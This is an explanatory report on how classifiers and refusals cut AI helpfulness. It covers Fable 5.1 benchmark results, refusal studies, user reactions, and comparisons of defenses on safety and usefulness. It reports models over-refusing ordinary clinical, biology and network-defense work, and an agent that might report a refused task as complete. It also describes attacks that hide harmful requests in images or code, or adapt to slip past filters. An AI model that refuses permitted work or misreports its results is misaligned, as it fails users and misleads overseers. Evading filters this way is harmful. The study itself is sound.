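On August 7, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts on the changes, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's testing.

The nurse is among those the update should help most. Anthropic expected far fewer fallbacks on everyday health questions, such as those about symptoms and lab results, and more support for clinical work. It continued to block virology, toxicology and molecular design as dual-use subjects, so the nurse's leaflet could still trigger a fallback. The company said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

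The 85% is a relative reduction, and Anthropic did not publish the starting rate. If biology had caused fallback in 2% of sessions, the new rate would be 0.3%. If it had been 0.2%, the new rate would be 0.03%, and the update would have helped a tenth as many people.

Fallbacks can also drop because the filter misses more of the requests it should catch. Suppose the old filter diverted 1,000 requests, of which 900 were harmless everyday questions and 100 were dual-use. After an 85% cut, 150 remain. If the new filter still catches all 100 dual-use requests, it diverts only 50 everyday questions. If it misses 40 of the dual-use requests, it diverts 90 everyday questions, and the cut is still 85%. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but gives no miss rate for the old or new classifier.

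In the first of these cases, two-thirds of the remaining fallbacks are deliberate. When a company removes mistaken fallbacks but leaves its policy unchanged, the total is likely to fall sharply without researchers in the blocked fields noticing any difference.

By then, Anthropic had also started sending flagged requests to a newer fallback model, Opus 5. Each remaining fallback therefore probably reduced the quality of the user's answer less than it would have in June, but a count of fallbacks doesn't measure this.

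### Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 and reported progress on cybersecurity. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reported a 60% reduction in false positives. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the same number differently, reporting that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

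The two descriptions can imply very different reductions in mistakes. If 70 of 100 interventions are mistakes and 30 are deliberate, cutting the mistakes by 60% leaves 28 mistakes and 58 interventions in all. Cutting total interventions by 60% while keeping all the deliberate ones leaves only 10 mistakes, a reduction of 86%. Axios also reported 85% fewer interventions for medical and biology questions, which is probably the same August improvement, not a second one.

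One small independent test fits the claim of progress. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave Fable 5.1 a set of programming tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, and reported that "it does security work now". Fable 5.1 solved 58 of 63 runs and Fable 5 solved 57, so the filter's earlier blocking had made almost no difference to the total.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports less encouraging results. The company ran the model with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks and again calculated both scores. This time, it counted a task as a failure in the second column if a fallback model had helped with any of it.

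| Test | Fallback counted | Fallback-assisted tasks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% |
| Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |

The legal research score fell by about a point, although the filters do not cover law. On Terminal-Bench, a fallback model assisted with 23 of 267 tasks. Judging by the percentages, 16 of those 23 passed, so a developer who set up fallback would have recovered most of the loss.

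SRE Bench shows why the gap between the scores is a poor substitute for the fallback share. The gap is 12 points, but a fallback model assisted with 195 of the 262 tasks (74%). Calculating from the percentages gives 32 passes among those 195 tasks (16%), compared with 28 among the 67 that Fable 5.1 completed alone (42%). This difference doesn't measure how much the filters lowered the pass rate, because the tasks that set off a cybersecurity filter may also be the hardest ones. Only a run without the filters could separate their effect from that of task difficulty.

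Counting every assisted task as a failure can also be too harsh, because Fable 5.1 may have done most of the work before the filter triggered. For a developer without fallback, though, the task would have stopped at that point, so counting it as a failure is correct.

In biology, the most detailed outside evidence comes from LatchBio, a bioinformatics company that had Fable 5.1 make 10,552 attempts at its benchmark tasks on the day of release. The model refused all of the long tasks and nearly all of the biosecurity and drug development tasks. On one benchmark of drug-related tasks, it answered 7 out of 100. These refusals are compatible with an 85% fall in biology fallbacks, because people ask a chatbot about their symptoms far more often than they ask for help designing a drug.

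Some of the refusals LatchBio encountered were clearly deliberate, such as those on how viruses evade immunity. It is less clear why the filters often blocked work on the human genome, including how a person's genetic variants affect their response to a drug, but never blocked questions about mice or zebrafish. The company might have reasons to treat human genetics more cautiously, or the classifier might have learned a crude association. LatchBio could not tell which from the outside, just as *RefusalBench* could not fully separate the effects of filters from those of the model's own training.

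The result also depended on the harness, the program that gives a model its instructions and tools. On the same tasks from the SpatialBench-Verified benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time with a harness called Pi and 16.8% with Claude Code. The filters also read the harness's text, so different wording around a task could push it over the threshold. The harness may also lead the model to take different steps. With Opus 5, the pattern was reversed on every benchmark outside biosecurity, so Pi is not worse in general.

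The timing of refusals gave LatchBio a clue about which check caused them. Most biosecurity refusals came almost at once, which suggests the input filter was responsible. On the other benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had started work. At the median, the model had written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands before one of these later refusals, and in 40% of them it had opened a type of data file common in cell biology. The check may have reacted to the data or to what the model was writing about them. Either way, a late refusal is worse for the user than an early one because the user loses the work already done.

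These refusals made the model itself hard to judge. LatchBio saw better statistical reasoning in Fable 5.1 than in Opus 5 but gave no numerical comparison, because Fable 5.1 answered only some of the tasks, and those differed in difficulty from the full set.

### Reporting the score of a filtered model

A single score for a filtered model is ambiguous, but a few more numbers would fix that. Testers should publish one score that counts fallback answers and another that treats them as failures, as Vals AI does. They should also publish the share of tasks on which fallback occurred, because it can be estimated closely from the two scores on some tests but hardly at all on others. Breaking that share down by subject would be more useful than giving only the average, since the figures relevant to a biologist and a lawyer would differ.

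The date matters because a company can change a filter without changing the model's name. Anthropic changed Fable 5's filters three times in the two months after its launch, making them stricter for some coding requests and looser for biology. A score from June is therefore a poor guide to August, and a September score for Fable 5.1 is a poor guide to its successors. The harness and the fallback model belong in the report too, since the refusal rate LatchBio measured nearly tripled when the harness changed. Testers would need the same details for OpenAI's and Google's models before comparing how much their filters and Anthropic's reduce helpfulness.

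A complete entry for SRE Bench would fit on two lines: Fable 5.1, tested by September 1, 2026, with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks, scored 22.90% with the fallbacks and 10.69% without them, and used a fallback on 74% of tasks. Sorting a sample of the flagged tasks by the company's published categories would then give an estimate of how many were flagged by mistake.

Calculating how much helpfulness the classifiers take away requires a score without them, which has to come from the developer. Anthropic has both Mythos and Fable, so it could run the same tasks on each and publish the difference. The Batch argues that a score without the classifiers would not settle the matter because it would describe a model that the public can't use. That is true for somebody choosing a model to buy, but the score is still needed to measure the classifiers' effect.

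## Studies of the people who are refused

LatchBio and the other testers counted refusals, but the count is the same whether a nurse rewords a question and carries on or gives up. To learn how much harm a false refusal does, researchers also have to study how people react and which people get the most refusals.

### Students defending a network

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analyzed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. The models refused 291 of them (12.2%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. All three models date from 2024.

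The models refused most often on some of the work that matters most during an attack. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off weak settings), 34.3% about analyzing malware and 22.7% about finding vulnerabilities, but none about reading logs.

Requests containing any of 11 security words, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", were 2.72 times as likely to be refused as the rest (30.5% against 11.2%). The two groups contain different requests and may also differ in subject, although the paper describes them as equivalent in meaning. The percentages also imply that only about 120 requests contained a listed word, accounting for about 36 of the 291 refusals, so most refusals must have had another trigger. A classifier that used a numerical summary of each request's meaning predicted refusals much better than one that used only the listed words and statements of authorization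 (area under the ROC curve 0.83 against 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing). Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models react to a general resemblance to harmful requests.

Students who said they had permission, for instance by mentioning that they were on the defending team, were refused more often (21.8% against 11.6%). When a request had both a security word and a statement of authorization, the refusal rate was 50.0%, but that appears to be 5 requests out of 10. In a stronger test, a language model removed the statements of authorization, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The rewriting sometimes changed other words too, so removing the statements may not explain the whole drop. The researchers suggest that a claim of permission marks a request as sensitive, or resembles the false claims that people use in jailbreaks.

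The exact rates are doubtful because a program detected refusals by searching for typical phrases. In a check of 200 replies, the program marked 100 as refusals and human readers marked 70. The two agreed on 80% of the replies, so 35 of the program's 100 were not refusals and it missed 5 that were. One of its search phrases was "potentially malicious", which could easily appear in a good answer about malware or system hardening, so the rates for those tasks may be too high.

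Campbell and colleagues attribute the refusals to the models' safety training. They tested no separate filter, so their 12.2% measures the models' over-refusal, not the helpfulness lost to an added defense. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) counts filter and model refusals separately for a newer model, Claude Opus 5. Out of 7,664 test prompts, Anthropic's input classifier stopped 794 and the model refused 790. Outside sources had labeled 517 of the 794 stopped prompts harmless. A student using a filtered model today could therefore get refusals from both the classifier and the model.

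### How people rate a refusal

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to rate chatbot replies on seven-point scales. Each participant sent eight prepared questions and read a motive for each, such as collecting classic jokes for a coffee table book or turning jokes into insults. Some participants got full answers to the harmless requests and refusals of the malicious ones, and the others got the reverse. The study produced 3,840 sets of ratings. The table shows the estimated score for a full answer and how that score changed for each of the other kinds of reply.

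| Reply | Satisfaction | Willingness to use again | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.49 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Plain refusal | −3.45 | −2.98 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | −2.19 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Refusal with an alternative | −2.74 | −2.25 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial answer | −1.41 | −1.21 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

These figures combine participants with harmless and malicious motives. Zheng and colleagues conclude that those with malicious motives reacted worse to refusals, but the sums of the paper's regression coefficients imply the opposite for plain refusals. A plain refusal lowered satisfaction by about 3.9 points if the request was harmless and about 3.0 if it was malicious. The average in the table therefore understates how much people dislike a false refusal.

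Partial answers did best, but the researchers had deliberately made them vague, with no sign that anything was missing. Participants still rated them at least as transparent as refusals that gave a reason. But participants were role-playing and had no real task that the missing details could spoil. A nurse might also be pleased with a friendly paragraph about overdoses that leaves out the dose. Ratings like these measure annoyance well but can't measure the harm from a gap the user doesn't notice.

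*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment, shows the same weakness more directly. It gave 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, along with correct answers, wrong answers and, for most participants, refusals. The refusals concerned uncertainty, not safety. Participants rated wrong answers as less accurate than correct ones but were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals. A company that used satisfaction scores to choose between a filter and a rewriter might therefore prefer a rewriter that produces wrong answers.

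Giving a reason for a refusal helped only when refusals were rare. With 2 refusals in 18 questions, a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With 4 in 18, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. If the same holds for safety refusals, an explanation will do little for a toxicologist whose questions trigger the filter every day.

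### Votes in Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people send their own prompt to two models and vote for the better reply or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) used a trained classifier to label the replies in 49,938 of these comparisons.

| Reply | Share of all replies | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
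| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Refusal for technical reasons | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Refusal for ethical reasons | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of comparisons against another model's normal answer, and technical refusals won 13%. People seem to mind a refusal more when it implies a judgment about their request. They were more forgiving when the prompt was clearly sensitive, which fits the stronger reaction to false refusals in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

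Answers with an ethical disclaimer won users' votes about as often as normal ones. Mai and colleagues counted hedged answers to harmless prompts as refusals, but these votes suggest that users often judge such answers less harshly.

The votes come from real requests, but some of those requests deserved a refusal, so the 8% doesn't measure false refusals. Users who vote also lose very little from a refusal when the other answer is good, whereas the nurse usually has only one chatbot open.

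### Whether people leave or try again

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used public chat logs to estimate how much a refusal changed the chance that the user sent another message. Because replies vary by chance, the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev compared such conversations and adjusted statistically for the content of all the prompts.

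Thirteen combinations of model and dataset had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was 17.4 points, for the original GPT-4 from March 2023, with a 95% interval from 6.5 to 28.3.

Users of Koala-13B, an early open model, were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but after adjustment the gap shrank to 3 points and was no longer clearly different from zero. People who send risky prompts often leave early regardless of how the model replies.

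Continuing a conversation after a refusal isn't a sign of satisfaction. Of the messages people wrote after a refusal, 58% repeated or reworded the request and another 20% used jailbreak tactics to try to get around the refusal. With GPT-3.5, 41% of the next messages were empty, which made the model try again and often produce what it had refused.

Kireyev studied only prompts that a moderation program had scored as at least slightly risky, and didn't separate false refusals from justified ones. Most of the users were enthusiasts and testers, whereas a nurse in a hurry may give up more readily, or may stay because they need the answer.

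### Who gets more refusals

The clearest differences in refusals so far are between occupations. Students defending a network and biologists using Fable 5 got many refusals because their ordinary work resembles what the safeguards are meant to stop. Researchers have also looked for differences between people who make the same request.

The best-known early study is *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024), in which GPT-3.5 received more than 225,000 requests, most of them after a short biography of an imaginary user. GPT-3.5 refused requests for conservative political arguments 44% of the time when the user was conservative and 76% when the user was liberal. It refused requests for liberal arguments 68% of the time for conservative users and 40% for liberal ones. The American football team a user supported could also change the refusal rate. Los Angeles Chargers fans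 were refused more often than most, for both political and other requests.

GPT-3.5 also refused requests for forbidden information, such as how people cheat on tests, more often when the user was a woman, younger or Asian American. These results are less certain because each group had only five biographies, all written by ChatGPT, and refusals of such requests also changed significantly between two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group. The political results did not have this problem. For both the political and the forbidden-information results, Li and colleagues kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for some users and answered for others, so ordinary requests would show smaller gaps. They also could not tell whether a filter or the model's training was responsible.

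Newer studies cover other kinds of stated identity. Claiming permission raised refusals in the cyber defense data, and describing the user as a biomedical researcher raised them for one Claude model in *RefusalBench*. If this is common, honest professionals who explain themselves may be refused more often than people who say nothing.

The evidence on language is thinner. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes two models that refused to explain how to run a deepfake advertising campaign when asked in English but answered when asked in Telugu. It also describes a model that mistook a student's name in a Telugu question for part of a school's name and then refused to answer. Speakers of less common languages may get weaker protection as well as mistaken refusals, but single examples can't show how often either happens. None of these studies compared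 dialects.

Feldmann and Gosain (2026) sent sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT and found stricter moderation on the websites than through the APIs. If the underlying models are the same, the websites may be adding a filter or hidden instructions. The burden would then fall mostly on the general public.

Some tests for bias overlook refusals. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of bias by nationality, Llama 3.1 refused some prompts and so gave no usable rating or reasoning. A test that averages only the ratings it receives could make a model look fair even if the model refused one nationality far more often than another.

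### Logging retries and abandoned sessions

A company that runs a filter could use its own logs to estimate part of how much the filter reduces helpfulness. For each flagged request, it would record the filter's score, whether the filter or the model refused, whether a fallback model answered, and whether the user then repeated the request, changed the subject or left. It should also record whether a repeated request eventually got an answer, how long that took, and whether the user came back within a week.

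People also leave after good answers, often because they have what they need, so the company needs a comparison group. In Kireyev's data for one version of GPT-4, only about 36% to 41% of users continued after the model answered. Kireyev's method is hard to apply to a filter because a filter's decisions on the same prompt seldom vary. The company could instead compare harmless requests that scored just above the filter's threshold with harmless ones that scored just below it, since the two groups should be very similar apart from the filter's decision.

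Suppose a filter refuses 1,000 harmless requests and lets through another 1,000 that score just below its threshold. After a refusal, 700 users leave, 250 reword the request and 50 change the subject. Of those who reword it, 150 get an answer, after two extra messages on average. In the group that was let through, 600 users leave. The filter therefore accounts for about 100 of the 700 lost sessions, plus the extra work for the 250 people who tried again. The next section covers how to value these losses.

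People would have to review a sample of the requests to confirm that they were harmless. Otherwise, attackers who left because of the filter would look like lost customers. The result would also apply only to requests near the threshold. A toxicologist whose questions score far above it may react differently, particularly after repeated refusals.

AI agents need a different record, because an agent may not reword a request or complain. Campbell and colleagues warn that a security agent could be refused, leave a system exposed and still report the task as complete. The log should therefore include an independent check of whether the task succeeded.

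Logs can't show what the lost work was worth. A user who leaves may find the answer elsewhere in a minute or may abandon a useful project, and the log shows a closed session either way. Logs also omit people who have learned not to ask certain questions.

Prompt rewriting is even harder to study this way. A nurse who doesn't notice that the question was altered has no reason to retry and may leave satisfied, so only comparing answers with and without rewriting would reveal the loss of helpfulness.

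## Comparing defenses on safety and usefulness together

Suppose a hospital tests several defenses, measuring how many attacks each one lets through and how many of its nurses' questions each one refuses. Usually no defense is best on both measures, so the hospital has to decide how much usefulness to give up for more safety.

### Dominance and the frontier

One defense dominates another if it is at least as good on both safety and usefulness and better on at least one. Someone who cares only about those two things has no reason to choose a dominated defense. The defenses that no other tested defense dominates form the safety-utility frontier.

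*DreamGuard* (2026), a paper on guards for AI agents, compares seven guards and an undefended agent on 48 unsafe cases and 52 harmless ones. In this plot, higher is safer and further right is more useful.

```
Safety rate (to the nearest 5%)
 75% |                                                   D
 70% |
 65% |                                                   T
 60% |
 55% |                                                   R
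 50% |                        G       P
 45% |
 40% |     S
 35% |
 30% |                                                   A
 25% |
 20% |                                                          N
     +--------------------------------------------------------------
      65%       70%       75%       80%       85%       90%       95%
                              Utility rate

D = DreamGuard   T = TS-Guard      R = TRACES     G = GuardAgent
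P = PolicyGuard  S = SafePred      A = AgentDoG   N = no defense
```

Only DreamGuard and the undefended agent are on the frontier. DreamGuard had the highest safety rate (72.9%), and no other guard beat its utility rate of 90.4%. The undefended agent had the highest utility rate (94.2%), but its safety rate was only 18.8%.

The frontier rules out some options but doesn't determine which of the remaining ones is best. It is also less certain than the plot suggests, because a few different outcomes would change it. DreamGuard succeeded on 35 unsafe cases and TS-Guard on 32, while the undefended agent succeeded on 49 harmless cases and DreamGuard on 47. The researchers who ran the test also designed DreamGuard.

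### Making the comparison fair

If a filter has an adjustable threshold, varying it traces a curve on this plot. Testing only the default setting gives a single point, and a poor default can make a good filter look bad. To draw the curve, researchers run the filter and the undefended model once each on every prompt and record the filter's scores and the model's answers. At any threshold, an attack succeeds if its score is too low to trigger the filter and the model's answer was harmful. A harmless request fails if the filter flags it or the model refused it. This shortcut doesn't work for rewriters, because each setting gives the model a different text to answer.

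Filters with similar F1 scores can perform very differently when compared at the same false positive rate. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) tests a new moderation model against several others, including DeepSeek. Iris and DeepSeek had almost the same F1 score on harmful requests, 88.8 and 88.5. With each model's threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe items, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful requests and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. Reasoning models tend to give scores near 0 or 1, so a threshold high enough to remove their false alarms also removes many correct flags. The 5% limit is about 100 times the share of queries that Anthropic's newest classifiers flagged in live traffic, and the gap between Iris and DeepSeek could be different at such low rates.

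A matched comparison can also show that part of a defense is unnecessary. Cognetti and Krishnamachari compared their input filter alone with a version that also reviewed some answers. When they tuned both to refuse the same share of harmless prompts, the review added little safety on the main test set and had no consistent benefit on a separate one.

The undefended model belongs on the plot because a defense can be worse than no defense. When Alotaibi and Ahmed added a safety instruction to Vicuna, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 8% to 39%. The instruction gave no measurable protection against attacks designed to overcome it, which succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 74% on the undefended model.

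The same instruction looks useful against weaker attacks. It cut the success rate of a ready-made string of gibberish from 32% to 13%. The filter for improbable text blocked every prompt that contained the gibberish but none of 100 attacks in fluent English. A fair comparison therefore needs attackers who know which defense they face and adapt to it. It also needs more than one kind of attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed's trained classifier let through 3% of attacks from their main method, but 19% from a second method that used a thirtieth of the search effort.

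Delay and compute use also matter when comparing defenses. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compared six guards for AI systems that act through a physical or simulated body, and found a consistent trade-off between safety, usefulness and efficiency. A much faster defense may still be worth choosing even if another dominates it on safety and usefulness.

### Eighteen configurations on one model

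Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, mapped the frontier between safety and usefulness for Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads both images and text. Many filters read only text, so an attacker can get past them by putting a harmful request in a picture. The paper's defense has the main model transcribe the picture and restate the request in plain language, and the filter then checks the restatement. A stricter version checks the transcription too. If the request passes, the model answers the original, so the rewriting doesn't change the question it answers.

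The researchers put each of 100 harmful requests into eleven disguises, including formal logic, computer code and several kinds of image. They counted the attack on a request as successful if any disguise worked. With Llama Guard 3 as the only defense, the average disguise worked on about 17% of requests, but at least one disguise worked on 66%. Reporting only the average would have understated the success rate of an attacker who can try all eleven by a factor of about four.

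The comparison covered 18 configurations: the undefended model, two published defenses, and three versions of each of five filters (alone, with the restatement, and with both checks). Only four were undominated, meaning that no other configuration was at least as good on both safety and usefulness and better on one of them. The table compares these four with the undefended model, using harmless prompts from the hard subset of OR-Bench.

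| Configuration | Attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defense (dominated) | 89% | 26% |
| SemanticSmooth, which paraphrases and takes a vote | 81% | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3 alone | 66% | 28% |
| Llama Guard 3 with both checks | 49% | 33% |
| WildGuard with both checks | 43% | 84% |

Adding both checks to Llama Guard 3 cut attack success by 17 percentage points and raised refusals of harmless prompts by 5. Replacing Llama Guard 3 with WildGuard cut attack success by another 6 points but raised those refusals by 51. The 6-point drop may be due to chance, because each attack success rate is uncertain by 8 to 10 points. A developer who looked only at attack success would choose WildGuard and refuse 84% of the harmless prompts instead of 33%.

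Giving the filters a transcription of each image made them block more attacks, but the increase in blocked harmless images varied widely between filters. With the transcription, Llama Guard 3 blocked 70 percentage points more of the image attacks and 9 points more of the harmless images. WildGuard blocked 84 points more of the attacks and 69 points more of the harmless images.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a range of thresholds for each filter, without the transcription, to see whether poor defaults explained the results. They allowed total refusals of up to 35%, about nine points more than the model's own rate. Within that limit, four of the five filters did best with a threshold that blocked nothing. The exception was Llama Guard 3, where a lower threshold cut attack success from 68% to 57% and raised refusals by two points. Even when the limit was 60%, no filter got attack success below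 56%.

The four filters may still be useful despite these results. The harmless prompts were ones that several leading models had refused, so a filter that uses up its budget on them might refuse few ordinary requests. The attacks were also disguised to get past filters of this kind.

Combining different types of defense did improve on the frontier. Adding SemanticSmooth to WildGuard with both checks reduced attack success from 43% to 30% and left refusals at 84%. The two defenses have different weaknesses. Paraphrasing breaks up requests disguised as code, while transcription exposes requests hidden in images. The researchers tried this combination with only one filter and one model. A system that refuses 84% of these prompts is also still impractical.

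Attacks succeeded much more often when the attacker adapted to the defense. Against WildGuard with the restatement, a language model that rewrote its request after each failure succeeded on 31% and 38% of requests in two runs, compared with 7% for a single rewrite. In the attacker's better run, the system answered 94% of the rewritten requests, but most answers were harmless because the attacker had removed the dangerous details to get past the filter. Counting every answer as a successful attack would have more than doubled the attack success rate.

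The defense also made 2.2 times as many calls to the main model as the filter alone and took 1.9 times as long. A second model, InternVL3, refused about 60% of a broader selection of the harmless prompts even without a defense, so changing the filter could do little to make the system useful on them.

### Stacking defenses

Companies often use several defenses together, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this by placing seven defenses around Vicuna and attacking the whole stack.

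| Setup | Attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 74% | 8% |
| Trained classifier alone | 3% | 26% |
| The other six defenses together | 57% | 82% |
| All seven together | 2% | 83% |

The classifier alone dominates the other six defenses combined. Adding those six to the classifier did not measurably improve safety, but it raised the refusal rate by 57 points.

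The full stack refused 83% of prompts, more than tests of its parts would suggest. If it refused only the prompts that at least one defense refused by itself, it would refuse 60%. Alotaibi and Ahmed calculate that it would refuse 81% if the seven defenses refused independently, but that calculation counts the model's own 8% refusal rate seven times. Counting it once and treating only the added refusals as independent gives about 68%. The measured rate is well above that, so the defenses must interact.

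The stack refused 23 of the 100 prompts that no defense had refused alone. Two of the defenses, the safety instruction and the random perturbation, change how the model generates its answer, and together they produced refusals that neither caused separately. The stack also refused 398 of a sample of 400 OR-Bench prompts.

Estimates from testing each part separately were also too optimistic about safety. For the six defenses without the classifier, they put the attack success rate at 47%, ten percentage points below the measured rate. A company therefore has to test the stack it plans to use, with the parts in the order they will run.

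Luo and Han found better combinations by testing 15 defenses against attacks chosen from a pool of 19. They looked for good choices at each stage of the process, then combined them. The table shows their three recommendations. The last column gives the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused. Neither model refused any of these prompts without a defense.

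| Combination | Reduction in attack success | Change in utility | Size of added models (parameters) | Added delay | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two input filters, a self-reminder and three output checks | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion | 2.16 s | 7.6%, 8.0% |
| Two input filters and two output checks | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | 0.48 s | 8.0%, 7.2% |
| Prompt Guard and WildGuard as input filters | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion | −0.02 s | 1.2%, 1.2% |

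Both larger combinations dominate the pair of input filters on attack reduction and utility, so by those measures the pair is worth considering only because it is small and fast. But if usefulness is measured by XSTest refusals instead of utility, the pair is the best of the three.

The two measures disagree because the utility score comes from ordinary instructions rather than XSTest prompts. A filter can change the answers to those instructions only by blocking them, so the pair must have blocked a fair number of ordinary instructions even though it refused only 3 of XSTest's 250 prompts. A frontier may therefore look quite different depending on which set of harmless prompts is used to draw it.

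In the single-stage results, Prompt Guard reduced attack success more, and utility less, than any of the eight rewriting configurations that Luo and Han tested. It cut attack success by 54.0% and utility by 0.8%. The safest rewriting configuration cut attack success by 30.5%, and the one that best preserved utility still lowered it by 1.5%. But the attack figures come from two older models and the utility figures from three other models, so the paired figures do not describe any one system. In the experiment by Mia and colleagues, a defense called Prompt Guard refused every prompt, so its performance depends heavily on the version and the setup.

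Luo and Han may have missed good configurations because they kept only the four with the best utility in each group before testing them against attacks. A configuration with slightly lower utility and much better safety would have been dropped before those tests. They also chose attacks based on how well they worked on undefended models, which may leave out attacks that work especially well against a particular defense.

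### Single scores

A developer comparing many defenses may want to rank them by one number. The USEIndex, from Mai and colleagues, combines the three results of their USEBench tests: accuracy u, attack success rate a and refusal rate r. Higher accuracy is better but higher values of the other two are worse, so the index uses 1 − a and 1 − r. It then takes the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product:

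USEIndex = ∛(u × (1 − a) × (1 − r))

A system that refuses everything would score 0.33 under an ordinary average because it is perfectly safe, but it scores zero under the geometric mean.

The formula also determines how much of a change in one of the three results offsets a change in another, since only the percentage change in each factor matters. Cutting attack success from 2% to 0.2% raises the safety factor from 0.98 to 0.998, or by less than 2%. A fall in accuracy from 77% to 75.6%, about 8 of USEBench's 570 questions, would cancel this out, though few people would consider those 8 questions as important as preventing nine-tenths of the successful attacks.

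Mai and colleagues report a score of 0.63 with no defense and 0.65 for the highest-scoring defense, SafeUnlearn, which retrains a model to forget harmful knowledge. These scores are not comparable because the undefended score uses averages over seven models, while SafeUnlearn's uses only Mistral v0.2 and Vicuna. SafeUnlearn raised refusals of harmless-looking prompts from 7% to 42% on Mistral and from 11% to 40% on Vicuna.

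SafeUnlearn, the retraining method mentioned earlier, raised Mistral v0.2's accuracy from 18% to 50%, mainly by fixing the format of its answers. If accuracy had stayed at 18%, SafeUnlearn's score would have been about 0.57.

CST, another retraining method, had the lowest score, 0.31, but the researchers tested it only on Llama 3. A calculation from the published results gives Llama 3 a score of about 0.8 with no defense, so comparing CST with the average of 0.63 greatly understates how much it lowered the score.

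*ASGUARD* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) uses a different overall score with a similar problem. It averages the fall in attack success with a robustness score based on exam accuracy and on refusals of toxic and harmless prompts. On one model, the paper's own retraining method scored highest, at 58.8 points, and a simpler method scored 58.7. But the simpler method produced a model that refused 98.5% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, compared with 70.5% for the top-scoring method and 12.9% for the original model. Park and colleagues describe the model that refused 98.5% as practically unusable, but readers could not tell that from the scores alone.

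### Expected cost

Calculating an expected cost makes the exchange rate explicit. Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, a the attack success rate and f the false positive rate. If H is the harm from one successful attack and R is the cost of refusing one harmless request, the average cost per request is

p × a × H + (1 − p) × f × R

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a company has to choose between a strict and a lenient defense.

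| | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 10% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 0.2% |
| Successful attacks per million requests | 10 | 30 |
| Harmless requests refused per million | about 20,000 | about 2,000 |

The strict defense prevents 20 more attacks and refuses about 18,000 more harmless requests. It therefore has the lower expected cost only if one successful attack does more harm than about 900 refusals. In general, the stricter of two defenses is better if

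H / R > [(1 − p) / p] × [(difference in f) / (difference in a)]

The result depends strongly on p, the share of requests that are harmful. If 1 request in 100 were harmful, the strict defense would be better whenever one successful attack was worse than about 9 refusals of harmless requests. Companies rarely know p precisely, so they should repeat the comparison with several values.

User logs can help estimate R. In the last section's example, 1,000 refusals caused 100 lost sessions and extra work for 250 people. If a lost session wastes 10 minutes of a user's time and the extra work takes 1 minute, the average refusal wastes 1.25 minutes. At that rate, 900 refusals waste about 19 hours. The loss would be much greater for a nurse who needed the answer for a patient.

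The formula can cover other outcomes too. Fallback usually harms the user less than a refusal. If it does a tenth of the harm, the strict defense in the example breaks even when one attack does as much harm as 90 refusals. For a rewriter, the company would replace f × R with the average loss in answer quality across all harmless requests. It can also add a penalty to every request for delay and computation.

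*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), a paper on filters that remove malicious documents before a model reads them, adds a penalty for sending a document to a further check. Without it, sending every document would give the lowest total penalty. The paper points out that only the ratios between the penalties affect the decision. It leaves the ratio of H to R to whoever governs the system and uses values from 1 to 20 as illustrations.

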